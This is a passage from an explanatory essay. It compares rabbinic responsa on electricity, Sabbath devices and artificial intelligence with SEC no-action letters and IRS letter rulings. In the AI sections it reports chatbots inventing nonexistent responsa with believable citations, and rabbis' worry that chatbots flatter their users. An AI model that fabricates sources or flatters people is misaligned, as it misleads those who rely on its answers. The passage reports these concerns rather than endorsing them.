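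As long as all electric lamps had filaments, a follower of Hoffmann and a follower of Karelitz could observe the same rule. Their rules differ for an LED, because Karelitz's objection applies to any circuit, while someone who objected only to fire has no reason to avoid the switch. Broyde and Jachter had already drawn this conclusion for fluorescent and neon lights, which they say halakha should treat as appliances rather than lights. Under Auerbach's principle, an LED would be permitted in theory but avoided in practice. Nevins permits all three devices in the table.

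Chukai Chaim's *Electric Sensors on Shabbos* (2023) slightly overstates the agreement among poskim when it reports that all of them think lights of this kind involve no burning. Abraham Isaac Kook, chief rabbi in Palestine under British rule, classed the use of electricity as burning. Few people know his responsa on the subject because they were not published until 1979, thirty years after the main debates.

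Reisner (2012) opposed Nevins's responsum in *A Dissent Justified*, and he too counts an LED as fire. As Nevins summarises the argument, one purpose of fire is to give light, so any device that gives light is a derivative of kindling. The objection is serious because Nevins relies on the same test of purpose and result when he forbids microwave ovens. He replies that the rabbis banned burning because it permanently changes the fuel and whatever is cooked over it, whereas light leaves nothing behind. But he also forbids electric heaters, even though warm air does not last either.

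Rabbis who agree that an LED involves no fire still differ on what to permit. Dror Fixler, a rabbi on the engineering faculty at Bar-Ilan University, found no ban on making light with an LED. But he concluded that people should not switch LEDs on, because the same technology runs consumer electronics and would bring weekday activity into the Sabbath. *The Use of Electricity on Shabbat* (2025), a responsum, argues more broadly that electricity in itself is no problem on the Sabbath, and points out that most modern devices, including LEDs and computers, do not heat up.

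A motion sensor also raises the question of whether the walker has switched on the light at all. *Sensors The Halchos of Psik Reisha* (Stein, 2025) applies the two principles behind the chair and the chicken to this question. A sensor light is closer to the chicken because it is certain to come on, so the answer depends largely on whether the walker wants the light.

According to *Shabbat and Festivals*, a guide to Sabbath law, people may walk down a street where sensors turn on lights, because they are only passing through. But they must disable a sensor light outside their own front door, because it is there to help family and guests. A rabbi answering a reader in Hidabroot's *Is it permitted to pass through an area with motion-sensor lights* is stricter, and forbids using an entrance if the light helps people find their way. That would also seem to rule out many dark streets.

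The dispute has practical consequences. In 2009 a couple sued their neighbours over an automatic light in a shared hallway, saying it kept them prisoner in their holiday flat every Sabbath. The Daily Mail, in *Religious row as Orthodox Jewish couple sue neighbours for 'imprisoning' them*, reported that they objected because of the ban on creating fire. If that were the only ground for avoiding the light, an LED might have solved the problem, because it has no glowing filament.

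### Machines built to fit the rulings

Halakha allows people to start work on Friday that finishes by itself on the Sabbath. Most authorities therefore let them set a timer in advance, and engineers have built more complex machines on the same principle. Megavolt, an Israeli site about electricity, describes how religious scholars work with engineers and scientists on such problems at the Institute for Science and Halacha in Jerusalem.

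The best-known example is the Sabbath lift, which runs on a fixed programme, stopping at floors and opening its doors without anyone pressing a button. Passengers therefore don't close a circuit, but the motor still draws more current when it carries them up. Auerbach saw nothing wrong with increasing a current that is already flowing, provided it heats no element or filament, and most authorities agree. Broyde and Jachter think this is permitted even on Karelitz's argument, since nobody "builds" a circuit that is already complete. The poskim Yitzchak Weiss and Binyamin Silber forbid it.

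The Zomet Institute, also in Israel, works with indirect action, called *grama*. It has approved specially designed telephones and computer keyboards, and its technology is used in an electric scooter for frail and disabled people. Someone sets up the scooter's circuit before the Sabbath. The rider then adjusts only the strength of the current, through a component that delays the response, so the movement is an indirect result of the rider's action.

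The idea comes from a case in the Talmud. When a fire is spreading, people may put barrels of water in its path, so that the barrels burst and put it out. Yet the Talmud forbids throwing grain into the air for the wind to separate from the chaff, although there too something else finishes the job. Later authorities explain the difference in three ways:

- Ovadia Yosef, a former chief rabbi of Israel, and others look at the delay. The wind acts at once, but the fire takes time to reach the barrels.
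- Joseph Soloveitchik, a leading American Orthodox rabbi, asked whether the force that completes the work is already present when the person acts. The wind is blowing, but the fire has not arrived.
- A third group asks whether the indirect method is the normal one. Farmers normally winnow with the wind, but people do not normally put out fires with barrels that burst.

The Zomet scooter is built to pass the first test. It may fail Soloveitchik's because its power supply is already running when the rider touches the control. It may also fail the third because a machine designed to work indirectly is working in its normal way. Broyde and Jachter apply this third view to timers and thermostats. Under it, nobody may bring a timer forward on the Sabbath, but people may put ice on a thermostat to make the heating come on.

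Even on the most lenient reading, indirect action is meant for cases of need or religious duty. This makes the scooter easier to defend than the Kosher Switch, a light switch for ordinary homes that makes a circuit more likely to close but does not close it directly. Dozens of Orthodox rabbis endorsed the switch, according to Nevins, and its makers advertised it with the slogan "Control Electricity on Shabbos!" But Miller, a rabbi whose responsum Yair Hoffman has translated, wrote that one "absolutely cannot permit" it. Nevins considers all such devices unnecessary because he finds no general ban on electricity for them to avoid.

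### Whether the questions are too narrow

In an essay in Sapir, a Jewish journal, a historian of Judaism and technology calls modern rabbinic responses to technology "peculiarly narrow and legalistic". The historian complains that rabbis have discussed many inventions solely to decide whether people may use them on the Sabbath. One of the first rabbis to mention the Zeppelin asked whether one could build a sukkah, the hut used at an autumn festival, underneath it. The essay traces the habit back to the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, when rabbis quickly took up printing, which affected their own teaching and authority, but said little about firearms.

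The author concedes that a small religion has reason to attend to its own affairs, since nobody else will. But firearms affected Jews too, and the author argues that discussing AI need not take time away from other concerns.

Some rabbis considered how electricity would affect the Sabbath as a whole, as well as whether using a circuit was forbidden. Moshe Feinstein, one of the most influential American authorities on Jewish law in the twentieth century, forbade most timers but allowed them for lights. He feared that machines could do all of a household's work and destroy the atmosphere of the Sabbath. Nevins writes about lost privacy, families absorbed in separate screens and work that follows people home. In *On the Limited Use of Electronics on Shabbat*, another dissent from Nevins's responsum, Spitz (2012) recalls a committee meeting at which members talked mostly about their own practice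 and the need to keep the day distinct from the working week.

This answers only part of the criticism. Broyde and Jachter believe that Feinstein was alone in his reason for banning timers, and common practice was to allow them. Most of these wider concerns are also about electricity's effect on one day, the Sabbath. When Nevins discusses the coal burned in power stations, for example, he mainly asks whether a person who flips a switch is responsible for burning it on the Sabbath, although he also urges readers to turn off appliances they do not need.

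The rulings are narrow partly because people ask about specific cases. The kibbutz members needed to know whether they could make one telephone call to save their chickens, and a general assessment of the telephone would not have helped them.

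## Rabbinic rulings on artificial intelligence

In June 2019 the Conservative movement's law committee approved a responsum on machines that make decisions, such as driverless cars, rather than doing one fixed thing, as a motion sensor does. The vote was 18 to none, with no abstentions. Daniel Nevins, who had also written the 2012 responsum on electricity, considers three questions in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019). The first is whether Jews are liable under halakha for what machines do on their behalf, such as work on the Sabbath. The second is whether halakha should shape the design of autonomous cars, medical systems and weapons, and whether these may make life-or-death decisions. The third is whether a robot could perform a religious duty, or count as a person, or even as a Jew.

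Nevins does not name an asker, and his questions are much broader than the one about the kibbutz chickens. He thought halakhic authorities had so far paid the subject almost no attention.

### Who answers for a machine

Nevins begins with the law of agency. In the Talmud, an agent's act counts as the act of the person who sent him, so a man can betroth a woman through a messenger. The rule does not cover wrongdoing. If one man sends another to steal an ox, the messenger is liable for the theft, because he should have obeyed God and not the sender.

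The Talmud then considers a courtyard, which can acquire ownerless property for its owner when the property lands there. If the property turns out to belong to someone else, two sages hold the courtyard's owner liable, Ravina because a courtyard has no obligations under the law and Rav Sama because it cannot refuse. Nevins found that the machines of 2019 also had no legal obligations and could not refuse, so a person remained liable for their actions. He writes that whipping a self-driving car for killing a pedestrian would be as absurd as punishing a courtyard for stealing a goat.

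It is harder to say which person is liable. Nevins lists the designer, manufacturer, seller and user, and suggests that they might share liability. A passenger in a driverless car neither steers it nor understands its software, so Nevins turns to the law of damage.

The Bible makes owners pay for damage done by an ox, a pit or a fire, and how much the owner of an AI system would pay depends on which of these it is compared to. The owner of an ox pays in full if it is known to gore, but half if the attack was out of character. Someone who lights a fire safely is not fully liable if a freak wind spreads it. Nevins says little about pits, but Sefaria's *AI and Halachah*, a teaching sheet and not a ruling, compares building an unsafe AI model to digging a pit that others might fall into. Nevins notes that under the ox comparison, an owner who reports a crash might owe nothing, because halakha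 treats the half payment as a fine and people who confess do not pay fines.

For driverless cars, he relies on a 2018 article by two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, in *Techumin*, a journal of halakha and society. Karelitz had held people liable for a car or motor plough they set going, even after they let go of the controls. Sprung and Malka answer that a driverless car does things its user could not have foreseen. They cite the medieval authority Nahmanides, who regarded a yoked animal as a tool in the ploughman's hands but said a pack donkey walks of its own accord. A car that picks its own route is more like the donkey. They also compare road users to two runners who collide in a park where both had permission to run and knew the risk. They conclude that users should not pay for freak accidents.

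Nevins calls their work excellent but worries that it could let people escape liability by using machines to put enough steps between themselves and the harm. He quotes Aharon Lichtenstein, an Orthodox rabbi who imagined a brilliant thief committing the perfect crime by indirect means. Nevins suggests that rabbis should perhaps be lenient about indirect action in ritual matters and stricter when it hurts other people. The responsum's first question is about liability in general, but his formal answer to it covers only the Sabbath. The responsum gives arguments on both sides about who should pay when a driverless car hits a pedestrian, but its formal rulings don't settle the question.

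### The three rulings

Nevins still counts typing an instruction on the Sabbath as a biblical violation, as he did in 2012. Speaking to a machine that determines how to do the job is less direct, so he compares it to asking a non-Jew to do forbidden work, which only rabbinic law prohibits. Illness, frailty, human dignity or a religious duty that falls on that day can override the rabbinic prohibition, so a frail person may travel by driverless car within the distance that Sabbath law allows. Anyone may arrange a machine's services before the Sabbath, provided the services do not spoil the day's rest.

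On life and death, he starts with a Talmudic case of two travellers in the desert with enough water for one. Ben Petora says they should share it and die together. Rabbi Akiva says the one holding the water may drink it, because "your life precedes the life of your fellow." Elsewhere a man under orders to kill or be killed asks the sage Rava what to do, and Rava tells him to accept death, since his blood may be no redder than the victim's. Ephraim Oshry, who answered questions in the Kovno ghetto during the Holocaust, reconciled the two. People may save themselves even if this endangers someone else, but they may not actively kill. Nevins derives a set of priorities for a car:

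1. Avoid danger to everyone nearby.
2. If a collision is unavoidable, damage property before people.
3. If someone's life must be at risk, protect the car's own occupants, while braking or changing lanes to spare the pedestrian.

Nevins formally rules that only humans may make life-and-death decisions, and that they must authorise lethal actions in transport, medicine and war. This rule is easier to apply to weapons than to cars, because a soldier can confirm a target but a car about to crash cannot wait for a human. Nevins opposes weapons that attack people without human direction, though he accepts automatic defences against missiles. He drops the requirement to consult a human when the delay would endanger life, as it nearly always would on the road. In practice, humans would decide beforehand, when they programmed the car's priorities.

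He discusses ritual using the example of the golem, an artificial man that mystics were said to be able to make. Tzvi Ashkenazi, a rabbi who died in 1718, asked whether a golem could count towards the ten people needed for public prayer. In the Talmud, Rabbi Ze'era speaks to an artificial man, gets no reply and returns him to dust. Ashkenazi reasoned that a golem could not count, because Ze'era would not have destroyed something useful for prayer. Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden, classed the golem as an animal in human form.

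Nevins agrees that a machine cannot be a person or a Jew, because it cannot feel responsible, fear failure or love, but it can still help with a ritual. The Talmud lets an elephant or a monkey carry the food that marks a Sabbath boundary, as long as a person receives it at the other end. A robot may therefore bring a prayer book to someone who cannot move, but a human must begin and complete the ritual.

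### What has changed since 2019

Nevins warned that the technology would move fast. Scribe Quarterly's *On One Foot* (2025) reprints his passage on the courtyard, by then six years old, and calls that span "several lifetimes for AI". The passage describes machines that usually follow predetermined "if…then" rules and cannot refuse an order within their operating limits. Today's language models learn from examples and do refuse requests, and developers also train them on stated values. Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026) describes one such set of values, the 30,000-word "constitution" that Anthropic published in January for its chatbot, Claude.

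Rav Sama's test was whether an agent can refuse, so a model that declines to help with a theft is less like a courtyard. But it still fails Ravina's test because it has no duties under halakha, and it has no money to pay with. As Nevins reads the Talmud, an agent takes over the blame only if it can both refuse and bear the consequences. His conclusion that a person remains liable therefore holds, though only one of his two arguments still supports it.

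Other premises are also dated. Nevins expected fully driverless cars in the near future, and companies now run driverless taxis. He wrote that there had been little progress in getting machines to understand meaning, which is hard to maintain now that people discuss their religious doubts with chatbots. The golem is also a weaker precedent now that machines can converse, because Ashkenazi and Emden were thinking of a creature that could not speak. Nevins anticipated this problem and relied on feeling and responsibility instead, but those are harder to check for than speech, which was Ze'era's test.

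### Bans on chatbots

Since 2023, much of the rabbinic argument has been about whether to use AI at all. The strictest rulings come from Hasidic groups, Orthodox communities that each follow a dynasty of rabbis. The Forward's *There is no Hasidic ban on tech* reports that more than a dozen rabbis of one small group, Skver, forbade all use of AI, comparing it to the unfiltered internet.

The leaders of Gur, a much larger group, followed in February 2026, according to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026). Their letter calls AI "the evil inclination of our generation" and forbids any dialogue with it, even for work, as well as customer service by chatbot. It allows some tools that only produce an output, such as image generators, under the supervision of a Gur office. The rabbis explained that many people had found in AI "a new, available and convenient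 friend" and become addicted to it. On this reasoning, the conversation itself is harmful even when the answers are correct.

In July 2025, the Karlin-Stolin Hasidim adopted guidelines that allow AI use under certain conditions. Adults may ask AI for specific information they need, but may not use it for entertainment. Teenagers may not use it even with their parents in the room, though the parents may consult it and pass on answers they have checked. Israel National News reports that the guidelines also warn against asking AI about halakha, because it may invent sources.

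In January 2026 leaders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen yeshivas, or Talmudic colleges, met in Lakewood, New Jersey, and called for a communal fast. Keene interviewed attendees for *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* They worried that AI users would grow accustomed to flattery and lose the ability to get along with other people. They also objected to AI in religious study, where the effort of reading, asking and answering is part of the duty. That objection would be stronger for a better model, which would save more effort.

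Some Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) mocked the meeting, and one joke was about the "AI-generated fast". Others doubted that a ban would work. *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) cites an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University, in which 94 percent of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least weekly and two thirds asked it halakhic questions. An informal survey cannot establish the true share, but reporting from Israel also suggests that Haredim use AI despite restrictions. For *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026), journalists tried a chatbot behind the strictest filter at a computer centre in Bnei Brak, a Haredi city, and within minutes it was discussing theologies that deny God. A Haredi man told Spiriton that friends had removed their stricter filters because these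 made AI useless for work.

Aaron Teitelbaum leads one branch of Satmar, the largest Hasidic group. In May 2026 he told his followers to keep away from any device that gives access to AI, including phones that rabbis had approved. In a speech reported by Israel National News, he said AI's victims were "descending directly into hell."

### Whether a machine can be a posek

Many rabbis who use AI still refuse to let it decide questions of halakha. *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch* (Amar, 2026) describes a December 2026 lesson in which Aharon Harel, head of the Moriah Yeshiva, explained why. His first objection is practical. AI has referred him to responsa that do not exist, with believable titles and references, and he finds fabrications almost every time he asks a complex question. He still uses it nearly every day "because it gets half the things right."

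Harel divides a posek's work into four parts. He says AI can help with the first, finding information, if the posek checks the sources in the books themselves. It must not do the second, choosing between the opinions of earlier authorities. It can offer a starting point for the other two, applying principles to complex cases and ruling on new issues. When someone asked Harel a question that he could not find in the Shulchan Aruch, AI gave him a useful direction, which he followed up in the medieval and later authorities and then with another rabbi.

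Harel thinks AI would be unfit to rule even if it stopped inventing things, because a posek needs humility and reverence for Heaven. "When people come to me and ask a halachic question, I am afraid," he says. A machine can apologise for a mistake, but it does not fear leading someone astray.

The strongest case against him comes from Michael Abraham, an Israeli rabbi. In *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings* (2023), Abraham argues that nobody today has the formal authority to rule on halakha that the Sanhedrin once had, and that people rely on poskim because they are experts. If a machine became equally expert, he argues, people could rely on it too. Rabbis could test its expertise by giving it the ordination exams and having poskim assess its answers. Abraham rejects as absurd Rabbi Menashe Klein's view that a Torah scroll checked by a person who erred is better than one checked by a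 computer that did not.

Abraham's premise fits the history of responsa well. People in London consulted Landau for his learning, though he held no office there. Abraham also has an answer to Harel's point about fear. If fear makes a posek careful, that care should show in the quality of the rulings, which rabbis can test. But a test cannot provide someone to take responsibility for a wrong answer, and Scribe Quarterly infers from Nevins's reasoning that a human must be responsible for any advice a chatbot gives.

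Abraham is less convincing on what a posek does. Yuval Cherlow, another Israeli rabbi, had objected that a posek fits the ruling to the person asking. Abraham replies that a posek should only lay out the options and the drawbacks of each, and let the asker choose. Binyamin Chuta, a Haredi posek, told Spiriton he fears that AI will list every opinion, "and then you'll just end up doing whatever is easiest for you." The Talmud's rule for an asker whose two sages disagree is closer to Chuta's view, since it does not leave the choice to the asker.

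Questions that earlier authorities have not discussed raise a further difficulty. In 2025 a reader objected that human judgement must decide halakha, especially on such questions, because halakha "is not in heaven". Abraham, in *Halakhic Ruling by AI*, answers that the machine imitates human judgement and rules as a human would have ruled. That is plausible for questions such as autopsy, which rabbis have argued about for two centuries, but less plausible for new ones. When Karelitz argued that closing an electrical circuit was a form of building, Auerbach rejected the idea, and a machine would have had to choose which of them to imitate.

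### How the rabbis learned the facts

Nevins learned about AI mainly by reading books on machine ethics and autonomous weapons. He also thanks an AI researcher and a physician who explained virtual health assistants to him. His reading gave him a broad view of the field, but that view became outdated as the books did.

Harel relies on his own daily trials, which are unsystematic but showed him the invented responsa at first hand. The Lakewood rabbis were reacting to the discovery that people could reach AI by dialling a number from a phone without internet access. Israel National News explains that a rabbinical committee in Israel can block such numbers and that the United States has no equivalent. The Karlin-Stolin committee was right about the invented sources, but its description of AI as drawing on databases of billions of documents is loose, since a language model composes its answers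 rather than simply looking them up.

The Zomet Institute, which designs devices for Sabbath use, has tried to teach rabbis such knowledge more systematically. The first class finished its course for rabbis on halakha and technology in July 2026, according to *איך פוסקים הלכה על AI?* ("How does one rule on AI?"; Amar, 2026). The participants were serving rabbis from across the religious and Haredi public. Their teachers included specialists in halakha and engineering, and the syllabus ranged from sensors and hospital equipment to AI and autonomous cars. The course aimed to help rabbis understand both the halakhic and technical sides of a question well enough to answer it themselves. Yaakov Ariel, Zomet's posek and one of the lecturers, told the graduates that technology was advancing so fast that many more rabbis would have to specialise. He had earlier ruled that AI may not decide halakha,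 while admitting that he had not yet seen much of what it could do.

Better technical knowledge would settle some of these disputes, such as how often a model invents a source, but it would not resolve the objections of the leaders of Gur, who oppose conversation with AI, or of the rabbis in Lakewood who value the effort of study.

### Whose ruling applies

Orthodox Judaism has no central body that could choose between these positions, and Byron (2026), in *The Jewish Case Against AI*, notes that the Lakewood meeting was not binding worldwide. Rabbis elsewhere write for their own communities. Student (2026), an American Orthodox rabbi, accepts that a ban may suit some people but says it will not work where he lives. He says parents there should instead teach children to write with AI without letting it write for them. Mann (2026), in *AI for Halacha*, addresses only readers who already use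 AI, and claims a broad consensus among rabbis "in our communities". Representatives of Chabad, a Hasidic movement known for its outreach, went further and asked the computer scientist Moshe Koppel to build a chatbot, Rav Dicta, that answers from rabbinic literature. Koppel says it is for study and should not replace a rabbi.

Picking one's own authority is normal in these communities, but a regulator could not let each company do the same. The permitted uses of a chatbot therefore differ. A Gur Hasid is forbidden to ask one for help with an invoice, while a Karlin-Stolin father may ask it a necessary question and bring his son the answer, and one of Harel's students may ask it where to start looking for a source.

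## Securities no-action letters and tax letter rulings in the United States

An American company with a question about securities or tax law has to write to the agency that enforces that law, whereas a Hasid can choose which rabbi to ask. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale and trading of investments, have answered with no-action letters since the agency's early years. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, answers with letter rulings.

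### A business broker writes to the SEC

Country Business, Inc. sold small businesses on behalf of their owners. A buyer who takes over a shop's goods, lease and equipment is buying assets, and a broker can arrange that without registering with the SEC. But some buyers prefer to buy the shares of the company that owns the shop. Shares are securities, and people in the business of arranging securities sales generally have to register as broker-dealers. In 2006 the firm's lawyer asked the SEC's staff to assure it that they would not recommend enforcement action if it arranged some share sales without registering.

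Anyone with a real plan may ask for a letter. The SEC's *Division of Trading and Markets No-Action, Exemptive, and Interpretive Letters*, a web page from the office that deals with brokers, says staff will not answer letters about unnamed companies or hypothetical situations. Askers must identify the exact provision and give all the facts needed for a conclusion, without trying to cover "every possible type of situation which may arise in the future". They must also explain why they see a problem and what they think the answer is, and the division encourages them to look up its earlier letters first. The SEC's *Division of Investment Management Submission Form for No-Action and Interpretive Letters*, from the office for investment funds, is a little more flexible about names and lets a client who wants to stay unnamed give a lawyer's name instead.

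SEC staff write the no-action letters, rather than the commissioners who head the agency. An assistant chief counsel signed the SEC's *Country Business, Inc. Request for No-Action Relief* (2006). He wrote that the staff would not recommend enforcement, and noted nine of the firm's statements in particular. Among other things, the firm said it would sell only small businesses, advertise only their assets, stay out of the decision whether to sell shares, and earn the same commission whether or not the sale involved shares. He added that different facts might require a different response and that he was not giving a legal conclusion.

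Landau's responsum on autopsy explains why it mattered that no patient was waiting. The Country Business letter lists nine facts that mattered but gives no reasons, so a reader has to guess which ones were necessary. The SEC's *Procedures Applicable to Requests for No-Action and Interpretive Letters* (1980) explains that in 1980 the Division of Corporation Finance, which oversees what companies disclose to investors, began to give some even shorter replies by writing an endorsement on the incoming letter.

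The SEC's instructions mention no fee, so the main cost is legal fees. Delay is harder to measure. In 2007 the SEC's inspector general found that Corporation Finance met its 30-day goal for commenting about half the time. The reply to Country Business has the same date as the request, but staff probably didn't decide the matter in a day. On the form in the SEC's *Requests for No-Action, Interpretive, Exemptive, and Waiver Letters*, applicants state whether a request is new or revised, and the firm's lawyer had most likely settled the wording with staff beforehand.

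A no-action letter gives limited protection because only the SEC's staff have given an assurance, so the commissioners and private parties can still sue. *No-Action Letters*, the SEC's guide for investors, says that other firms may sometimes rely on a letter if their facts are substantially similar.

SEC staff withdraw a no-action letter by announcing its withdrawal. In 2018 they withdrew two letters from 2004 that had helped investment advisers to rely on proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote shares. Carlton Fields' *Use of Non-Binding SEC Staff Guidance Called Into Question* saw this as a possible sign that the SEC was moving away from informal guidance generally. In *SECret Garden*, a speech she gave as an SEC commissioner, Peirce (2019) said that the two letters should never have been issued and that an industry had grown up around them. Their withdrawal therefore affected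 many more firms than the two that had requested them.

### A taxpayer writes to the IRS

The tax process is more formal, and the answer gives the asker more protection. The IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025) sets out the rules for 2026. Taxpayers generally have to ask before they file their return, and only about their own tax. The IRS ordinarily refuses questions from trade associations and questions already under audit or in court. It also refuses to rule on hypothetical situations or to choose between alternative plans, and each year it publishes a list of other topics it will not rule on.

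A request for a tax letter ruling must contain a complete statement of the facts and copies of the relevant contracts, wills and other documents. The taxpayer declares under penalty of perjury that the statement is true. The request must also discuss the authorities for and against the taxpayer's view. The IRS expects the taxpayer's lawyer to write this discussion, which a posek does himself when he writes a responsum.

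Lawyers in the IRS's Office of Chief Counsel write the rulings. They contact the taxpayer within 21 calendar days and give the taxpayer another 21 to supply any missing information. The taxpayer is entitled to one conference. The lawyers also consider whether a change to the transaction would allow a favourable ruling. If they still intend to rule against the taxpayer, they say so near the end of the process and offer a chance to withdraw the request. If the taxpayer withdraws, the office can notify the IRS officials who handle the taxpayer's returns. Because taxpayers can withdraw, unfavourable rulings are probably under-represented among those available to the public.

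RSM's *Annual Revenue Procedures Exempt Organizations* lists a standard fee of $43,700 for a tax letter ruling, and reduced fees of $3,450 and $9,775 for certain small organisations. Fees did not change for 2026. For most people, paying the full fee is worthwhile only if the tax at stake is several times as large.

The taxpayer may rely on the ruling, and auditors take it into account when they examine the return. The IRS can revoke a ruling that was wrong or that no longer fits the law because the law has changed. The revocation generally applies only to the future, unless the facts have materially changed. A taxpayer who wants more certainty can ask for a closing agreement, which is final except in cases of fraud, malfeasance or misrepresentation of a material fact.

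### Which answers other people may use

Other taxpayers don't get this protection. Section 6110 of the tax code makes letter rulings public, with identifying details removed, but paragraph (k)(3) bars people from using or citing them as precedent. The IRS also tells its staff not to rely on "unpublished rulings" in other cases. That term includes publicly available letter rulings, because the IRS counts a ruling as published only if it appears in the *Bulletin*.

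The IRS publishes revenue rulings, which state its conclusion on a set of facts for everyone's benefit. Some of these rulings began as letter rulings. IRS staff may use revenue rulings as precedents where the facts are substantially the same. After answering a taxpayer, the IRS decides separately whether to make its answer general. Publication did not give Landau's responsa this status, and later rabbis decided for themselves how much weight to give them.

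Tax advisers study other taxpayers' letter rulings anyway, since these show how the IRS's lawyers look at a transaction. The rulings do not settle how much tax anyone else owes, but they can help a taxpayer whose position turns out to be wrong avoid one common penalty. The taxpayer can avoid it by showing that there was "substantial authority" for the position, and Treasury regulations count letter rulings issued since late 1976 towards this, though a ruling more than ten years old generally has very little weight.

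No statute makes SEC no-action letters precedents either, and for about 35 years the SEC did not generally publish them. Peirce recounts that at a symposium in the late 1960s, Kenneth Davis, a professor of administrative law, told the SEC's chairman, Manuel Cohen, that the letters were law and that secret law was "an abomination". Cohen replied that an unpublished letter "may be lore, l-o-r-e, but it is not law". In 1968 the staff of Corporation Finance reported writing about 5,000 no-action letters a year, roughly 80 percent of the SEC's total. Soon afterwards the SEC decided to publish the letters, though a requester can ask for up to 120 days of confidentiality.

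Lawyers had been collecting no-action letters before that. One told the same symposium that his firm kept copies of any letter it heard about, because they helped in drafting new requests. Jenkins Law Library's *No Action, Interpretative, Exemptive Letters* lists commercial databases that go back to 1970 and 1971. *Priming the Corp Fin No-Action Pump* (2007), a post on a blog for deal lawyers, describes how lawyers use the letters in international takeovers. Before asking for relief, they check whether the staff have already handled a deal in the country involved. Nasdaq's request over its bid for the London Stock Exchange looked easy because the staff had already handled many British deals.

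In practice, securities lawyers treat the letters much like case law, and their shared training in reading them is a small interpretive tradition. The drawback is that outsiders lack this training. Peirce thought that Davis "may have had the better of the argument" in practical terms, especially about guidance that is still unpublished. She had heard of examiners checking firms against draft no-action letters and notes of telephone calls. In a speech carried by the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2024), she complained that some guidance exists only in "the high-priced whispers of a select few attorneys or auditors". Publishing every letter would address that problem, but it would do less for a small firm that cannot tell which of nine listed facts decided the case.

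### From one broker to every broker

The SEC staff had given a similar letter to another business broker, International Business Exchange Corporation, in December 1986, twenty years before Country Business received its own. Other brokers wanted the same treatment without each having to ask for a letter. One of them, Southeast Business Exchange, urged the SEC in *Securities Transfer Exemption Parameters for Main Street Business Brokers* to turn the two letters into a general exemption.

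The rule became general on 31 January 2014, when the staff issued a letter in answer to six lawyers, according to *SEC No-Action Letter Addresses "M&A Brokers"* (2014). The letter covered any "M&A Broker" (mergers and acquisitions broker), which the staff defined as someone who arranges the transfer of a privately held company to a buyer who will actively run it. From then on, a broker who fit the definition did not need a separate letter. This is hard to reconcile with the division's refusal to answer questions about unnamed companies.

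The new letter was also much more generous, as *SEC Provides No-Action Relief to M&A Brokers* (Rockas and Dorum, 2014) explained to clients of the law firm Skadden.

| Point | Country Business, 2006 | M&A Brokers, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may rely on it | The firm that asked | Any broker who fits the definition |
| Size of the company sold | Small businesses only | Any size, if privately held |
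| Negotiations | Limited role | May take part |
| Advertising | Assets only | The company itself |
| Advice on selling shares, and valuing them | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Help with the buyer's financing | Unpaid introductions to lenders and help with loan forms | May help find an outside lender for pay, if disclosed |
| Power to bind buyer or seller | None | None |

The earlier letters do not explain why the size limit disappeared, but politics may. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to exempt such brokers on 14 January, and Morgan Lewis' *Congress Codifies SEC Staff's M&A Broker No-Action Letter with a Tweak* (2023) suggests that the staff acted to prevent a statute.

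In December 2022, Congress passed a registration exemption for brokers who sell companies. It largely follows the 2014 letter but restores a size limit. The company sold must have had annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation below $25 million, or revenue below $250 million. The law firm Morgan Lewis considered the statute a firmer basis for brokers than a staff letter, but did not know whether the letter would survive. The staff withdrew it on 29 March 2023, the day the exemption took effect, according to another law firm, Miller & Martin. Unregistered brokers who had sold larger companies under the letter for nine years could no longer rely on it. Jewish codes also absorbed earlier responsa, but a posek could still cite a responsum after a code had absorbed it.

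### What judges make of the letters

Donna Nagy, an American law professor, wrote the fullest study of how courts use no-action letters, *Judicial Reliance on Regulatory Interpretations in SEC No-Action Letters* (1998). She found that judges had variously called the letters law, orders, rulings, informal opinions and prosecutorial decisions. Many courts treated the staff's informal readings as if the full Commission had adopted them, and deferred to them without analysing the provision in dispute. Nagy argued that the law does not justify this, and proposed a framework for examining a letter before relying on it.

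Two cases from the 1990s show the confusion. Shareholders may put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting, and the SEC's Rule 14a-8 lets the company leave one out only on certain grounds, such as that it concerns ordinary business. In 1992 the SEC's staff let the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel leave out a proposal against discrimination based on sexual orientation, and announced that they would treat other proposals about ordinary employees the same way. New York City's pension funds sued because the SEC had not consulted the public first. They lost on appeal in 1995, when the court held that no-action letters do not legally bind anyone and that the funds could sue the company instead. Go Syfert's *New York City Employees' Ret. Sys. v. Sec. & Exch. Comm'n*, a record of later citations, shows that in 1997 a lower court in New York agreed that the letters were not binding but still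 held that they deserved deference.

Automatic deference has been harder to defend since *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. The National Law Review's *Second Circuit Applies Loper Bright to Reject Reliance on SEC Definition* (2026) describes an order in which the appeals court in New York applied that ruling to the SEC. The court refused to defer to the agency's view of who counts as an investment adviser and set aside a finding of liability. If the SEC's own position no longer settles what a statute means, a staff letter can hardly do so. A letter's reasoning can still persuade a judge, but the Country Business letter contains none.

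Courts have also become more willing to review letters. The CFTC, which regulates futures markets, gave a no-action letter to a project that ran PredictIt, a website where people bet on elections, and then withdrew the letter. In 2023 a federal appeals court in New Orleans held that people affected by the withdrawal could challenge it. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability*, a law review article about the case, stresses that a no-action letter is still less than a promise not to enforce. Review protects people who relied on a letter, but it may make officials more reluctant to issue one. In Bloomberg Law's *SEC, CFTC Come Under Fire for Letters Blessing Company Actions*, lawyers said the litigation might lead regulators to change how they issue letters.

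### The SEC stops answering on shareholder proposals

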